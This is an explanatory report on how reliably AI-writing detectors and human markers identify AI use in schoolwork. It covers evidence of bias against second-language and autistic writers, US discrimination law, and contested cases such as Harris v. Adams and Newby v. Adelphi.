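The advice is sound, but the percentages are easy to misuse. The researchers labelled every published original as human, although nobody knows which authors in 2023–25 had used AI, so the 27% figure for theology is not a false-positive rate. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also take the gap between subjects as a sign that detectors behave unevenly. The same detectors flagged no theology or political science abstracts from 2013–15, so greater use of AI by recent authors in those fields is at least as good an explanation.

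If a school allows this kind of editing, flagging an edited version is a false alarm, but if it bans all AI help, the same flag is correct. Given one older original and one edited version, Pangram would score the edited one higher about 98% of the time. This sensitivity to AI wording makes it unsuitable for enforcing a rule that permits some AI wording.

The editing was also not especially light, since the instructions asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, without limiting it to grammar. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested several detectors on edited text and found that the amount of editing greatly affected detection. EditLens, the type of model behind Pangram 3.0, flagged about 8% of passages after extremely minor polishing, 13% after minor polishing and 65% after major polishing.

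Published abstracts are also usually denser, more formal and shorter than student essays, and journals edit them. The ones in this study averaged about 180 words. We can't tell from Karr and colleagues' data whether the flag rate for edited school essays would be lower or higher than 80%.

The contrast with the 3% in the peer-review study shows how much a study's methods affect the error rate. Saha and colleagues told the chatbots to preserve the content, discarded results that had grown too long, used texts about twice as long, and counted only a clear AI label. Karr and colleagues counted any score above the midpoint. There is no single error rate for "AI-edited work", because the rate depends on how much editing the student did and which detector result the school acts on.

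#### Percentages, ideas and disguised text

Turnitin's percentage does not reliably show how much of an essay AI wrote. In Atamhenwan's test, it often overstated the AI share of essays that contained 15% to 40% AI writing and understated the share when the true figure was 70% or more. A student who used a little AI with permission could therefore receive a score suggesting much more. This makes Atamhenwan's assurance, quoted in Times Higher Education, that students who use AI openly and within the rules "have nothing to fear" too optimistic. Turnitin replied that its scores rise with the amount of AI writing, and that results from artificially mixed essays may not apply to real ones.

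Newer models have reduced this weakness but not removed it. The leading chatbots tested by Desai and colleagues identified AI prose 77% to 81% of the time when AI had written or edited text based on a person's ideas, compared with at least 95% when the text was entirely AI's work. The lower rates are partly due to a strict definition that counts tiny AI edits as AI prose.

In the reverse case, where a student takes ideas from a chatbot but writes the text alone, a detector of AI prose should correctly label the text as human-written. A school that forbids AI planning therefore can't enforce that rule with ordinary detection software. Desai and colleagues also tested IdeaLens, which tries to detect AI ideas, and it identified them in 68% of such texts.

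Students who set out to deceive have a further advantage, because tools that reword AI text can sharply reduce detection.

### Short answers

Detectors also get worse as texts get shorter. When Gehring and Paaßen cut their essays in stages from about 300 words to 50, all four detectors lost accuracy. In *SnapJudge*, Pangram 4's catch rate on mathematical and scientific writing also depended strongly on length.

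On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still made few mistakes, although it wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-written. GPTZero missed considerably more AI writing than Pangram did. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the passages, which is probably the right response.

Much schoolwork is short. Three sentences on why the Roman Republic fell, or a paragraph explaining photosynthesis, would give most detectors little text to analyze, and students have few ways to word the correct answer differently. Turnitin requires at least 300 words, which excludes much of what younger students write.

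### Whether teachers and other readers do better

In a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, neither 89 trainee teachers nor 200 experienced ones could reliably tell ChatGPT's essays from students' own, although there were some signs that experience helped. Both groups were also too confident in their judgements. Gehring and Paaßen cite the study as evidence that manual detection is unreliable, but many teachers believe they can recognise AI writing without software. Overconfidence is a particular danger in schools because the teacher who becomes suspicious is often the person who decides what to do next.

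Scarfe and colleagues ran a more realistic test at the University of Reading. They used GPT-4 to answer unsupervised online exams in five undergraduate psychology modules and submitted the answers under the names of invented students. The markers, who did not know about the test, raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions earned marks about half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

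This result, also published in 2024, comes from normal marking, when nobody had asked the markers to look for AI. The same markers might have missed less than 94% if they had been looking. Markers are probably more alert now, but the models have also improved.

The Open University, a British distance-learning university, tested how markers perform when they are looking for AI-written answers. According to NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, 43 markers graded 944 answers to 59 questions between March and July 2024 and flagged any they suspected were AI-written. The Association of Colleges reported that markers saw ten genuine student answers and six AI answers to each question. They marked half the answers, took a short training course on recognising AI writing, and then marked the rest.

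After the training, the markers caught more AI answers, but they also wrongly accused many more students. According to The Open University, they said they felt more confident and could explain their "gut feeling" better, but had started to see the hallmarks of AI everywhere. Deciding who had written each answer also added substantially to their workload.

The hallmarks did appear in AI answers, but they also appeared in genuine ones, particularly those of weaker students. A vague answer that repeats the question and never applies the course material could come from a chatbot or from someone who hasn't understood the course. NCFE's summary recommends offering study-skills support in either case before starting any misconduct process. This support would help an innocent student and would do the school little harm if the student had used AI.

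Training improved detection at every level of study except level 3, the level of A levels in England. AI answers also scored particularly well at that level. This may be because level 3 questions ask for more description and less critical application, and the markers found descriptive tasks harder to judge. However, most of the markers' work was at university level, so the result for school-age work should be tested on a larger scale.

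Some readers do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles was written by a human or a chatbot. Five readers who often used AI for their own writing judged every article, and their majority view was wrong about only one, which beat most of the detectors tested. People who rarely used AI did little better than guessing.

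This doesn't contradict the studies of teachers. Regular users of AI may learn to recognize its writing patterns over hundreds of hours, while a short course can teach a list of warning signs without teaching how often those signs also appear in students' own writing. But the Russell study used published articles, most of which were probably more distinctive than a typical school essay, and it pooled five readers' opinions, while a teacher marking essays has only their own.

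The admissions staff in the study by Isley and colleagues had more relevant experience, but they too did only moderately well. A teacher who has read a student's writing all year has an advantage that none of these readers had, and may notice a sudden change in vocabulary or argument. That is a reason to ask the student about the work, since a tutor, a parent or a good week could also explain the change.

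### The case for limited detector use

Hao makes the most careful case for keeping detectors. He works at ETS, which produces the GRE, so he writes from an exam provider's perspective. He accepts that reliably detecting AI text in open, everyday conditions remains an unsolved problem. But he argues that banning detectors because of their mistakes would be like banning cars because of accidents, when society has instead made rules for driving.

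Hao's argument is strongest for standardised writing tests. Candidates answer questions from a known set, under supervision and in a fixed time. The testing organisation holds thousands of answers that it knows people wrote, so it can train a detector on that kind of essay and measure how often the detector is wrong and whether its error rate differs between groups of candidates. Hao also disputes the view that detectors are always biased against second-language writers, but that question needs separate evidence.

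When questions are fixed, an organisation can also generate perhaps 200 AI answers to each one in advance and search a candidate's essay for passages that overlap with them. Hao says this can sometimes reveal AI material even in an essay that mixes human and AI writing, which other methods struggle to do. It also gives the candidate and the examiner two texts to compare, as text-matching software does. Someone must still judge whether the overlap suggests AI use, because people also write similar sentences when a question is predictable. The method becomes impractical when there are many questions or teachers keep changing them.

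Hao's own experiment doesn't establish that a detector is safe to use on individual students. It covered two questions and 200 human essays. He reports how well the detectors ranked AI essays above human ones, but not how many honest writers they would flag at a given cut-off. The test set had 100 human essays, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%.

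Hao sets demanding conditions for responsible use of detectors. A school would need figures for how its detector performs on writing like its students', and would need to repeat the check as new models appear. It shouldn't rely on scores for short answers or for essays that may combine a student's writing with AI's. Detectors can disagree about the same essay, so the school also needs other evidence, such as drafts or records of the writing session. Hao wants institutions to agree on shared rules and explain them to students, instead of leaving each teacher to decide. He also wants them to set some writing in class so that teachers can compare it with work done at home.

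Karr and colleagues add that schools must follow privacy law before they upload students' work to an outside service. They would also penalise students only when drafts and human judgement support the accusation.

An exam board could meet most of these conditions for a common essay question, because it has the staff to test software, a large stock of genuine answers and a formal appeals process. A teacher who pastes a student's paragraph into a free detection website meets almost none of them. A school could come closer by using one approved detector, at a strict setting, on long essays for which it had banned all AI writing. It would also need to treat a flag only as a reason to look further.

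## Which students are wrongly flagged

A detector with a low overall false-positive rate may still wrongly flag some groups of students much more often than others. Teachers can also unfairly accuse one group more often than another even when the detector is equally accurate for both, so a gap in accusations doesn't prove that the software is at fault.

### The 2023 study of second-language writers

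The concern about students writing in a second language began with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). In that study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum, but only about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The forum essays answered questions from the TOEFL, a test of English for speakers of other languages. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

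Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays because their wording was too predictable, since people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell to 11.6%. When they had it simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%.

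The rise in flags is weaker evidence against the detectors than the fall. ChatGPT had reworded the essays that were flagged more often, so a detector that flagged them was arguably right. In the case of the fall, the detectors flagged far fewer essays after a chatbot had edited them than before, so an honest student could have avoided suspicion by using the tool that the school was trying to detect.

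The study was small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the detectors relied on the old GPT-2 model. The two groups also differed in more than their first language, since the TOEFL writers were doing a different task in a different country. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI detection in Russian, criticises researchers for focusing mainly on who the writers are when they look for unfairness. The conditions in which people write can also affect a detector's result.

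### Why detectors built for one exam gave a different answer

In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Jiang and colleagues built their own detectors for GRE essays. They reported accuracy close to 100% and found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native English speakers. Like Hao, Jiang works for ETS, which produces the exam.

Both studies can be right. As Schnell explains, Liang and colleagues tested widely available detectors on essays from existing collections, while Jiang and colleagues developed and tested their own on essays from a single exam, the GRE. A detector trained on many GRE essays, including those by second-language writers, can probably learn that plain vocabulary is normal in human answers. A general-purpose detector may have been trained on few such essays.

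A school that buys a general-purpose detector can't assume it is as fair as the GRE detectors. GRE candidates are also applying for postgraduate study, so they usually know much more English than a twelve-year-old who has recently arrived in the country.

### Newer detectors and second-language writing

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, reran the 2023 essays through the 2025 version of Plagramme, a commercial detector. They also tested it on Czech essays by learners and by native-speaking schoolchildren, using up to 100 texts from each collection.

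| Essays | Wrongly flagged by Plagramme |
|---|---|
| TOEFL essays from the 2023 study | 23.1% |
| American eighth-graders' essays from the 2023 study | 0% |
| Czech essays by learners | 2% |
| Czech essays by native-speaking schoolchildren | 1% |
| Czech essays by proficient learners (29 essays) | 0% |
| Czech essays by native speakers aged 16–18 (29 essays) | 3.5% |

The English result is a clear improvement, since even the best detector in 2023 wrongly flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. But flagging nearly a quarter of one group's honest essays and none of the other's would still be unacceptable in a school. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown. Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain it, because Plagramme's scores for these essays had almost no relationship to how predictable the wording was.

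In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the native speakers'. Limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so, and Czech's complicated word forms give learners many chances to make mistakes. The learners' essays became more predictable as they became more proficient. If the same is true in English, a detector that relies on predictability might be more likely to flag a careful advanced learner than a beginner.

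Al Ali and colleagues also found an apparent bias against learners that came from a difference in formatting. One detector they had trained themselves correctly recognised 72% of the native-speaking schoolchildren's essays as human-written but only 52% of the learners'. The schoolchildren's files contained an unusual type of space character. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the figure for the native speakers fell to 42%, below the learners'.

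Turnitin tested its own detector in 2023 and reported no statistically significant bias against English learners in submissions that met its 300-word minimum. The company found a significant difference in shorter texts, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. This difference matters because English learners may write less in the time available. It matters especially if a teacher uses another detector that accepts short answers.

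No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give error rates for Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram on English learners' school essays. A very low overall false-flag rate still limits how large the gap between English learners and other students can be. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged at most 0.3% of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. If second-language applicants had written a fifth of those essays and received every false flag, their rate would be at most 1.5%.

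The error rate per essay rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues counted mixed labels and accepted lower confidence. The same increase would raise the highest possible rate for that group to roughly 15%. A school would also need to repeat the check on its own students' writing.

### School essays by language, race, income and disability

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test on school writing. It tested 16 publicly available detectors, some of them versions of the same program, on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. English learners wrote about a quarter of the essays. None of the detectors was a commercial product that schools commonly buy.

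Most of the 16 detectors classed English learners' essays as AI-written more often than other students' essays, after the researchers controlled for length and perplexity. But the effects were often small. The researchers tested each detector for differences by language status, race, gender and family income, and only 12 of the 64 comparisons showed an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to count as meaningful. Four of those 12 concerned English learners, and in all four the detector flagged their essays more often.

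Most of the four detectors with the clearest bias were also inaccurate. Two of them did worse than chance at distinguishing student essays from AI essays in a separate set. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, gave English learners and other students almost identical scores on average. Schools can therefore probably avoid some of the unfairness by not using weak free detectors, though good overall accuracy doesn't prove that a detector is fair.

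Most of the detectors were less likely to flag essays by students from poorer families than essays by better-off students. Race and gender had little consistent effect on their own, but among English learners, the detectors flagged non-White students much more often than White students. A school could miss a disparity like this if it checked its results by race and by language separately.

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four open detectors, including Desklib, on a partly overlapping collection of essays. They work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which has its own AI detector. Their figures seem to be the share of human-written essays that each detector correctly recognised as human. If so, Desklib recognised 85% of essays by students who weren't English learners and 77% of essays by English learners.

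The same detector recognised 87% of Black students' essays and 86% of White students'. It recognised 65% of essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students, though that figure came from at most 184 essays. It recognised 81% of essays by students with disabilities, compared with 84% for students without. Another detector, ZipPy, did better on essays by students with disabilities than on those by other students, so the direction of any bias depends on the detector.

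These figures are rough. Basu and colleagues say they tested the detectors on human writing alone, but they report precision, which normally requires both human and AI texts. The gap they found for English learners is also hard to reconcile with the nearly equal Desklib scores that Stowe and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from the cut-offs, since Basu and colleagues used each detector's default, while Stowe and colleagues chose theirs using sample essays.

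Dialect may matter as well. Three of the four detectors recognised clearly fewer texts as human-written when they were in African American Vernacular English than when they were in Standard American English. Desklib recognised only 20% of the African American Vernacular English texts and 35% of the Standard American English texts, so it isn't fit to judge either group. The dialect samples were informal messages such as tweets, so the results are a reason for caution with short, informal schoolwork, such as a post on a class discussion board.

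### What changes when an editor polishes the English

When a study compares different groups of writers, something other than language may explain the difference between them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem by comparing documents with their edited versions, so that the English changed but the author and content stayed the same. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, along with the versions that native-speaking professional editors corrected between 2018 and 2025.

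The study ran both versions through 13 open detectors. Nobody had used ChatGPT on the documents from 2018 to 2022, so any flag on those was almost certainly false. The false-positive rates on the originals ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
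| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing text to sound more like native English made MAGE less likely to flag it falsely, as in the 2023 experiment, but made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to do so. Heavier editing generally moved each detector's scores further in the same direction. A student who gets help with their English from a tutor or parent therefore can't know whether the help will make a false flag more or less likely.

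The changes in score were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors. The extreme false-positive rates also partly reflect how Park and colleagues set up the test. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the cut-off for each one. A detector that flags everything at 0.5 might still separate human from AI writing at a different cut-off. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the same years, as another table shows MAGE's rate falling from 21.9% to 8.9%.

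The documents came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers and has an interest in showing that a detector's flag doesn't prove its customers used AI. The company banned AI rewriting but let its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors, so the edited versions may include some software corrections. Most of the documents were academic papers or application essays. The study included no commercial detectors, school assignments or native speakers' originals, so it can't show how much more often schools' detectors flag second-language students than their classmates.

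### Why an even error rate may be impossible

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that some false flags are unavoidable because students write in so many different ways. Garland applies the total variation distance limit to each group of students separately, so a detector's false-positive rate for a group must be at least its catch rate minus the distance between that group's writing and AI writing.

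Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI essays. If the distance for one group is 0.95, the formula allows a false-positive rate of zero for that group. If another group writes in a more standard style and its distance is 0.7, the detector must wrongly flag at least 10% of that group's essays. The company could raise the cut-off to protect the second group, but the detector would then catch fewer AI essays.

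The mathematics is sound for a detector that is given only one finished text. It doesn't show how large the gap is in any real school, because nobody has measured these distances for groups of students. Garland is right that better detectors can't remove the limit for a given group and a given AI. But if the two kinds of writing barely overlap, the limit may be too low to matter.

### Autistic writers

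Several autistic students and academics have said people or software mistook their writing for AI. Chambers and Kelley describe a student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation, and a professor who was accused of using AI to write emails. Clinical descriptions of autistic language often include words such as "formal" and "repetitive", which people also use to describe chatbots.

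To test the idea, Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums where people tell similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to exactly 300 words, so that length couldn't explain the difference, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

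The difference is about five extra false flags per 1,000 posts if people wrote all of them. That is statistically significant but small, and the study can't show whether the difference exists in schools today. It used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's writing. The posts were informal and dated from 2010 to 2024, and AI may have written some of the later ones. Nobody confirmed who was autistic, and some people in the general forums surely were, which could have made the measured gap smaller than the real one.

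The posts from the autism forums were at least as hard to predict as the others, so predictability didn't explain the result either. The study gives schools a reason to test current detectors on essays by autistic students who agree to take part, but it doesn't show that a flag on an autistic student's essay is usually wrong.

### From a flag to an accusation

The best-known evidence on race is about accusations rather than detection software. In a Common Sense Media survey published in 2024, about 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. Chambers and Kelley report that Black teenagers were twice as likely to say this as White or Latino teenagers. RAND's more recent survey measured students' fear of being accused, so it doesn't update those figures.

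The survey relies on teenagers' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the accusations were false. Still, there is no obvious reason why Black teenagers would be twice as likely to falsely deny using AI. The racial gap also doesn't match the tests on school essays, where race alone had little consistent effect on detectors' results. This suggests that teachers' decisions may be part of the cause, but no study has followed the same students from the detector's result to the accusation.

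Even with an unbiased detector, one group of students can face more false accusations than another if teachers check more of its essays. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 honest essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of both. If teachers check every essay from the first group and only 200 from the second, they will see about ten false flags in the first group and two in the second. Students in the first group are then five times as likely to be falsely accused.

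Teachers may also expect less of some students. In Education Week's *Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About* (2023), an advocate named Cruz-Gonzalez said that English learners often face unconscious bias from educators about their language and academic strengths. A teacher who expects little of a student may find an essay suspicious just because it is good. Stowe and colleagues found no significant bias when they asked human experts to identify AI essays, but a teacher usually knows who wrote the essay.

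Some research treats a detector's flag as an accusation. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, combines six experiments in which detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native speakers' texts and 3.2% of native speakers'. It concludes that a non-native speaker is about 17 times more likely to be falsely accused. But the experiments measured only flags, and the number of accusations depends on how teachers respond to them.

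English learners can also be wrongly accused when a detector is right. Karr and colleagues point out that these students may legitimately use AI to translate or clarify their own ideas. New York City's moratorium exempts tools that English learners need. If a student there used such a tool and a detector correctly flagged AI wording in the essay, accusing the student would still be wrong.

A school can find out where unfair treatment begins by counting, for each group of students, how many essays teachers checked, how many the detector flagged, how many students teachers accused and how many cases they later dropped. If the detector flags a much larger share of one group's checked essays, the school should test the software on work it knows those students wrote themselves. If the flag rates are similar but the accusation rates differ, changing the detector won't solve the problem.

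### What US discrimination law asks of a school

American civil rights laws apply to how schools use AI detectors, though none was written with detectors in mind. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars schools that receive federal money from treating students differently because of race, colour or national origin. A school that checked only English learners' essays, or accepted a White student's drafts as proof while rejecting a Black student's similar drafts, would risk breaking this law. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 also requires public schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers that prevent students from participating equally.

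The law is less settled when a school treats everyone alike but its detector wrongly flags one group more often. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that individuals can't sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone. Federal agencies could still pursue such cases under their own regulations, but in April 2025 the president ordered them to give these cases low priority. Evidence that the school treated their child differently would therefore give a family a stronger federal case than a study of the detector's error rates.

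Federal guidance is a less stable basis for a school's policy than the statutes, because a later administration can withdraw or replace it without a vote in Congress. Education Week reported that in June 2023 the Justice and Education Departments published fact sheets reminding schools of immigrant students' rights. A school should check that such guidance is still in force before relying on it.

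Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid disability discrimination. If a student has an official plan, a teacher should check whether it allows dictation or word-prediction software before treating the student's text as suspicious. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school that wants to remove a student with a disability for more than ten school days in a row for misconduct must first review whether the disability caused the behaviour. That review doesn't establish whether the student used AI, so the school still needs evidence of the misconduct.

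## What happened when accusations were contested

Few disputes over AI-written schoolwork reach a judge, and American courts have long been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026). Two rulings, one in favor of a Massachusetts high school and one against a New York university, describe in unusual detail what the accusers knew and how they reached their decisions.

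### Harris v. Adams: a history project in Hingham

In autumn 2023, all eleventh-graders at Hingham High School had to research a topic for the National History Day contest. One student in an advanced history class worked with a partner on a short documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. In December their teacher, Susan Petrie, concluded that AI had written parts of their draft script. The student's parents sued. The fullest account of the case is the federal magistrate judge's ruling, Levenson's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

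The student handbook did not mention AI, but it banned plagiarism and cheating, including "unauthorized use of technology during an assessment". That autumn the student had attended an English lesson about using AI only with permission and citing it. Petrie said she had told her history class that they could use AI to brainstorm topics, but not for their notes, script or final project. The student testified that he was confused about the rules and thought the English lesson applied only to English.

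Turnitin flagged parts of the script. Petrie then checked the document's revision history and saw that the pair had pasted in large passages. The student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The script also cited books that do not exist, one supposedly by "Jane Doe", and did not acknowledge any AI tool.

Petrie showed the student the Turnitin and revision results on 20 December. The next day the student met Andrew Hoey, the head of social studies. According to Hoey, the student admitted copying AI text from Grammarly and later described the exact request he had typed. Hoey met the student's parents on 22 December.

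The school gave the student zero for his notes and draft script. He could start the project again, alone and on a new topic, with no cap on his mark for the final version. He also had to attend a Saturday detention, and the school's honor society initially rejected him. His grade for the year was a C-plus. Petrie calculated that it would have been a B-minus if she had marked the disputed work on quality alone, with the copied script earning 24 points out of 30 despite its invented books.

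The parents wanted the court to clear their son's record and raise his grade before he applied to universities. They argued that the school had violated his constitutional right to due process by punishing him severely for something it had not expressly banned. The Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that a public school that suspends a student for up to ten days must explain the accusation and let the student respond. Hingham had done both, although it had not suspended him. The court could have overturned the punishment itself only if it had found conduct that "shocks the conscience".

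Levenson refused the parents' request on 20 November 2024. He accepted that a lower grade might do lasting harm to the student's applications, but he thought the parents were unlikely to win. In his view, a school does not have to anticipate every kind of misconduct in its rules. This is reassuring for a district like Manassas, whose student code does not mention AI, but an explicit rule would have given the parents less to dispute. Hingham added one to its handbook the following year.

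The parents also argued that copying from AI is not plagiarism because AI is not an author. Fishman's definition creates much the same difficulty. Levenson saw no need to settle the question, observing that students may not copy from the Bible or *Beowulf* without attribution, though their authorship is also obscure. Two of the school's three findings, unfair advantage and unauthorised technology, did not depend on authorship.

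The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but the family admitted that the student had used AI, so the judge did not have to decide how reliable the tools were. His ruling was preliminary, and Meyer reported in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* (2024) that the lawyer said the case would continue. But by February 2025 the parents had agreed to dismiss their claims for good, according to Law360 (2025), so the case never went to trial.

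### Newby v. Adelphi: an essay with a score of 100%

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. A tutor from his support programme helped him with an essay on Christianity and Islam for a history course. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%. According to Marber's ruling in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Professor Micah Oelze gave it a zero, met Newby three days later and reported him the same day.

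The university had little other evidence. According to Newsday, the accusers thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring. Oelze reported that Newby had mentioned using Grammarly, but Newby denied that AI had written the essay. He also submitted results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

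On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze told Newby by email that he had expected Lacombe's team to reach its own decision about responsibility. He advised Newby to write back that the essay "was not written with AI". Newby appealed, and two days later Lacombe rejected the appeal, saying a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient.

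The penalty was only a workshop, but the finding would have stayed on Newby's record. His parents hired a lawyer when they learned that he could be expelled for a second offence, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

Constitutional due process does not generally bind private universities. Under New York law, the court had to decide whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules. Adelphi argued that only its academic integrity code applied, but Judge Randy Sue Marber held that its general conduct code applied too. Under that code, students could have an adviser and a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and the university could find misconduct only if the evidence made it more likely than not.

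Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. She found that Oelze's email had undermined his own accusation. Newby also had no chance to consult an adviser, and Lacombe did not consider the results from the other two detectors. Lacombe issued the original decision and then handled the appeal, so the promised right of appeal meant very little.

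Marber's point about the other two detectors concerns fairness, not accuracy. A 0% score from an unproven detector is weak evidence of innocence, but a university that counts a detector's score against a student can't reasonably refuse to consider scores in the student's favour.

Marber did not rule on whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's score was accurate, although CBS News reported that the court found he had not used AI to cheat. She sits on a trial-level court, and no higher court appears to have reviewed the decision, so other judges do not have to follow it.

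### Why Hingham won and Adelphi lost

Plagiarism Today attributes Newby's success to the type of dispute, which was mostly about what had happened rather than what counts as misconduct. Adelphi had little evidence beyond Turnitin's score and an impression that the essay was too good. In Hingham the main facts were fairly clear, and the school had the pasted text, the invented books and the student's admission in addition to Turnitin's result.

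But the two judges also applied different legal tests. If Newby had attended a public high school and sued under the Constitution, he might well have lost. A compulsory workshop is a much lighter penalty than a suspension, so the school would have needed to do little more than hear his side. Levenson quoted an earlier decision that "procedural due process does not guarantee satisfactory, or even correct, outcomes", so a school can act lawfully and still punish an innocent student.

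Adelphi lost partly because it had promised students more than it gave them. Promising less might protect public schools in court, but it would be a poor way to treat a fourteen-year-old. Some private schools do not have that option. In California, for example, they owe students "fair procedure", according to the law firm LCW.

### Disputes that never reach a ruling

A more recent school case ended without a decision on the evidence. In November 2025, a student in Palo Alto, California, handed in an essay on Arthur Miller's *The Crucible*. As Cartwright reported in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*, the family's lawsuit alleged that a checker had flagged the essay as 76% AI. The teacher made the student rewrite it and lowered his score to 65 out of 100. His father said he had provided drafts, notes, timestamps and the revision history, but the school still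 refused to withdraw the accusation.

If the family's allegations are accurate, the school dismissed the same kind of record that Hingham had used to support its case. The family dropped the lawsuit on 2 September 2026, after the student had moved to another school. That doesn't show the accusation against him was right, since a lawsuit is expensive and he no longer had to deal with those teachers.

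Families who sue are unusual, because suing takes money, time and a willingness to make the dispute public. The students in both school cases had excellent grades, and the one in Hingham was aiming for elite universities, so a single low mark mattered a great deal to him. A family with less money or less at stake may accept a zero.

Accusations must be far more common than lawsuits, given how many teachers use detectors, but nobody publishes a record of the accusations that students accept or teachers drop. Court cases therefore can't show how often accusations are false, or whether most schools investigate as thoroughly as Hingham did.

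Surveys have not filled this gap. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates in 2024, and 9% of those who used AI said they had cheated with it. His 2026 survey included no questions about cheating, false accusations or discipline, the Miami Herald reported.

### What the ombudsman in England and Wales expects

University students in England and Wales can dispute a decision without going to court or needing a lawyer, through a free review by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct describes the number of AI complaints as low, although universities say they are handling more cases internally. It suggests that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light or the university treats the case as a chance to learn. The OIA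 can't tell from complaints how much AI use goes undetected.

The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, not the student. The university should tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so, and share all the relevant evidence, including any detector report. Universities may use detectors, but the people deciding the case must understand the software's strengths and limitations and weigh its results against other information. The OIA does not set a detector score that would be enough for a finding of misconduct.

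It accepts several other kinds of evidence. A university may compare the essay with the student's earlier work if it identifies the pieces and lets the student explain any difference in approach. The university may also use a file's metadata, such as when it was created or edited, but should explain what it thinks the metadata shows. It can also ask for notes and drafts. Decision-makers should consider whether a disability, or writing in a second language, has made the student's style look suspicious.

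The university may also hold an interview, or viva, to test whether the student understands the work. Students should know beforehand that the questions will be about the work's content. The university should usually allow for how long ago they wrote it, because a student who can't recall a source after three months may only have forgotten it. Separately, the university should let students explain how they prepared the work.

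If the university finds that misconduct was more likely than not, it should give its reasons and explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough. The OIA reports two problems that better software would not solve: dissatisfied students have often had no full explanation of why the university decided against them, or no fair chance to answer the evidence.

### Universities that gave up detectors

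Some universities have stopped using detection software. The University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses dropped it in 2024, according to *Catching the wrong students* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI. The University of Waterloo in Canada followed in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin University in Australia did so in January 2026.

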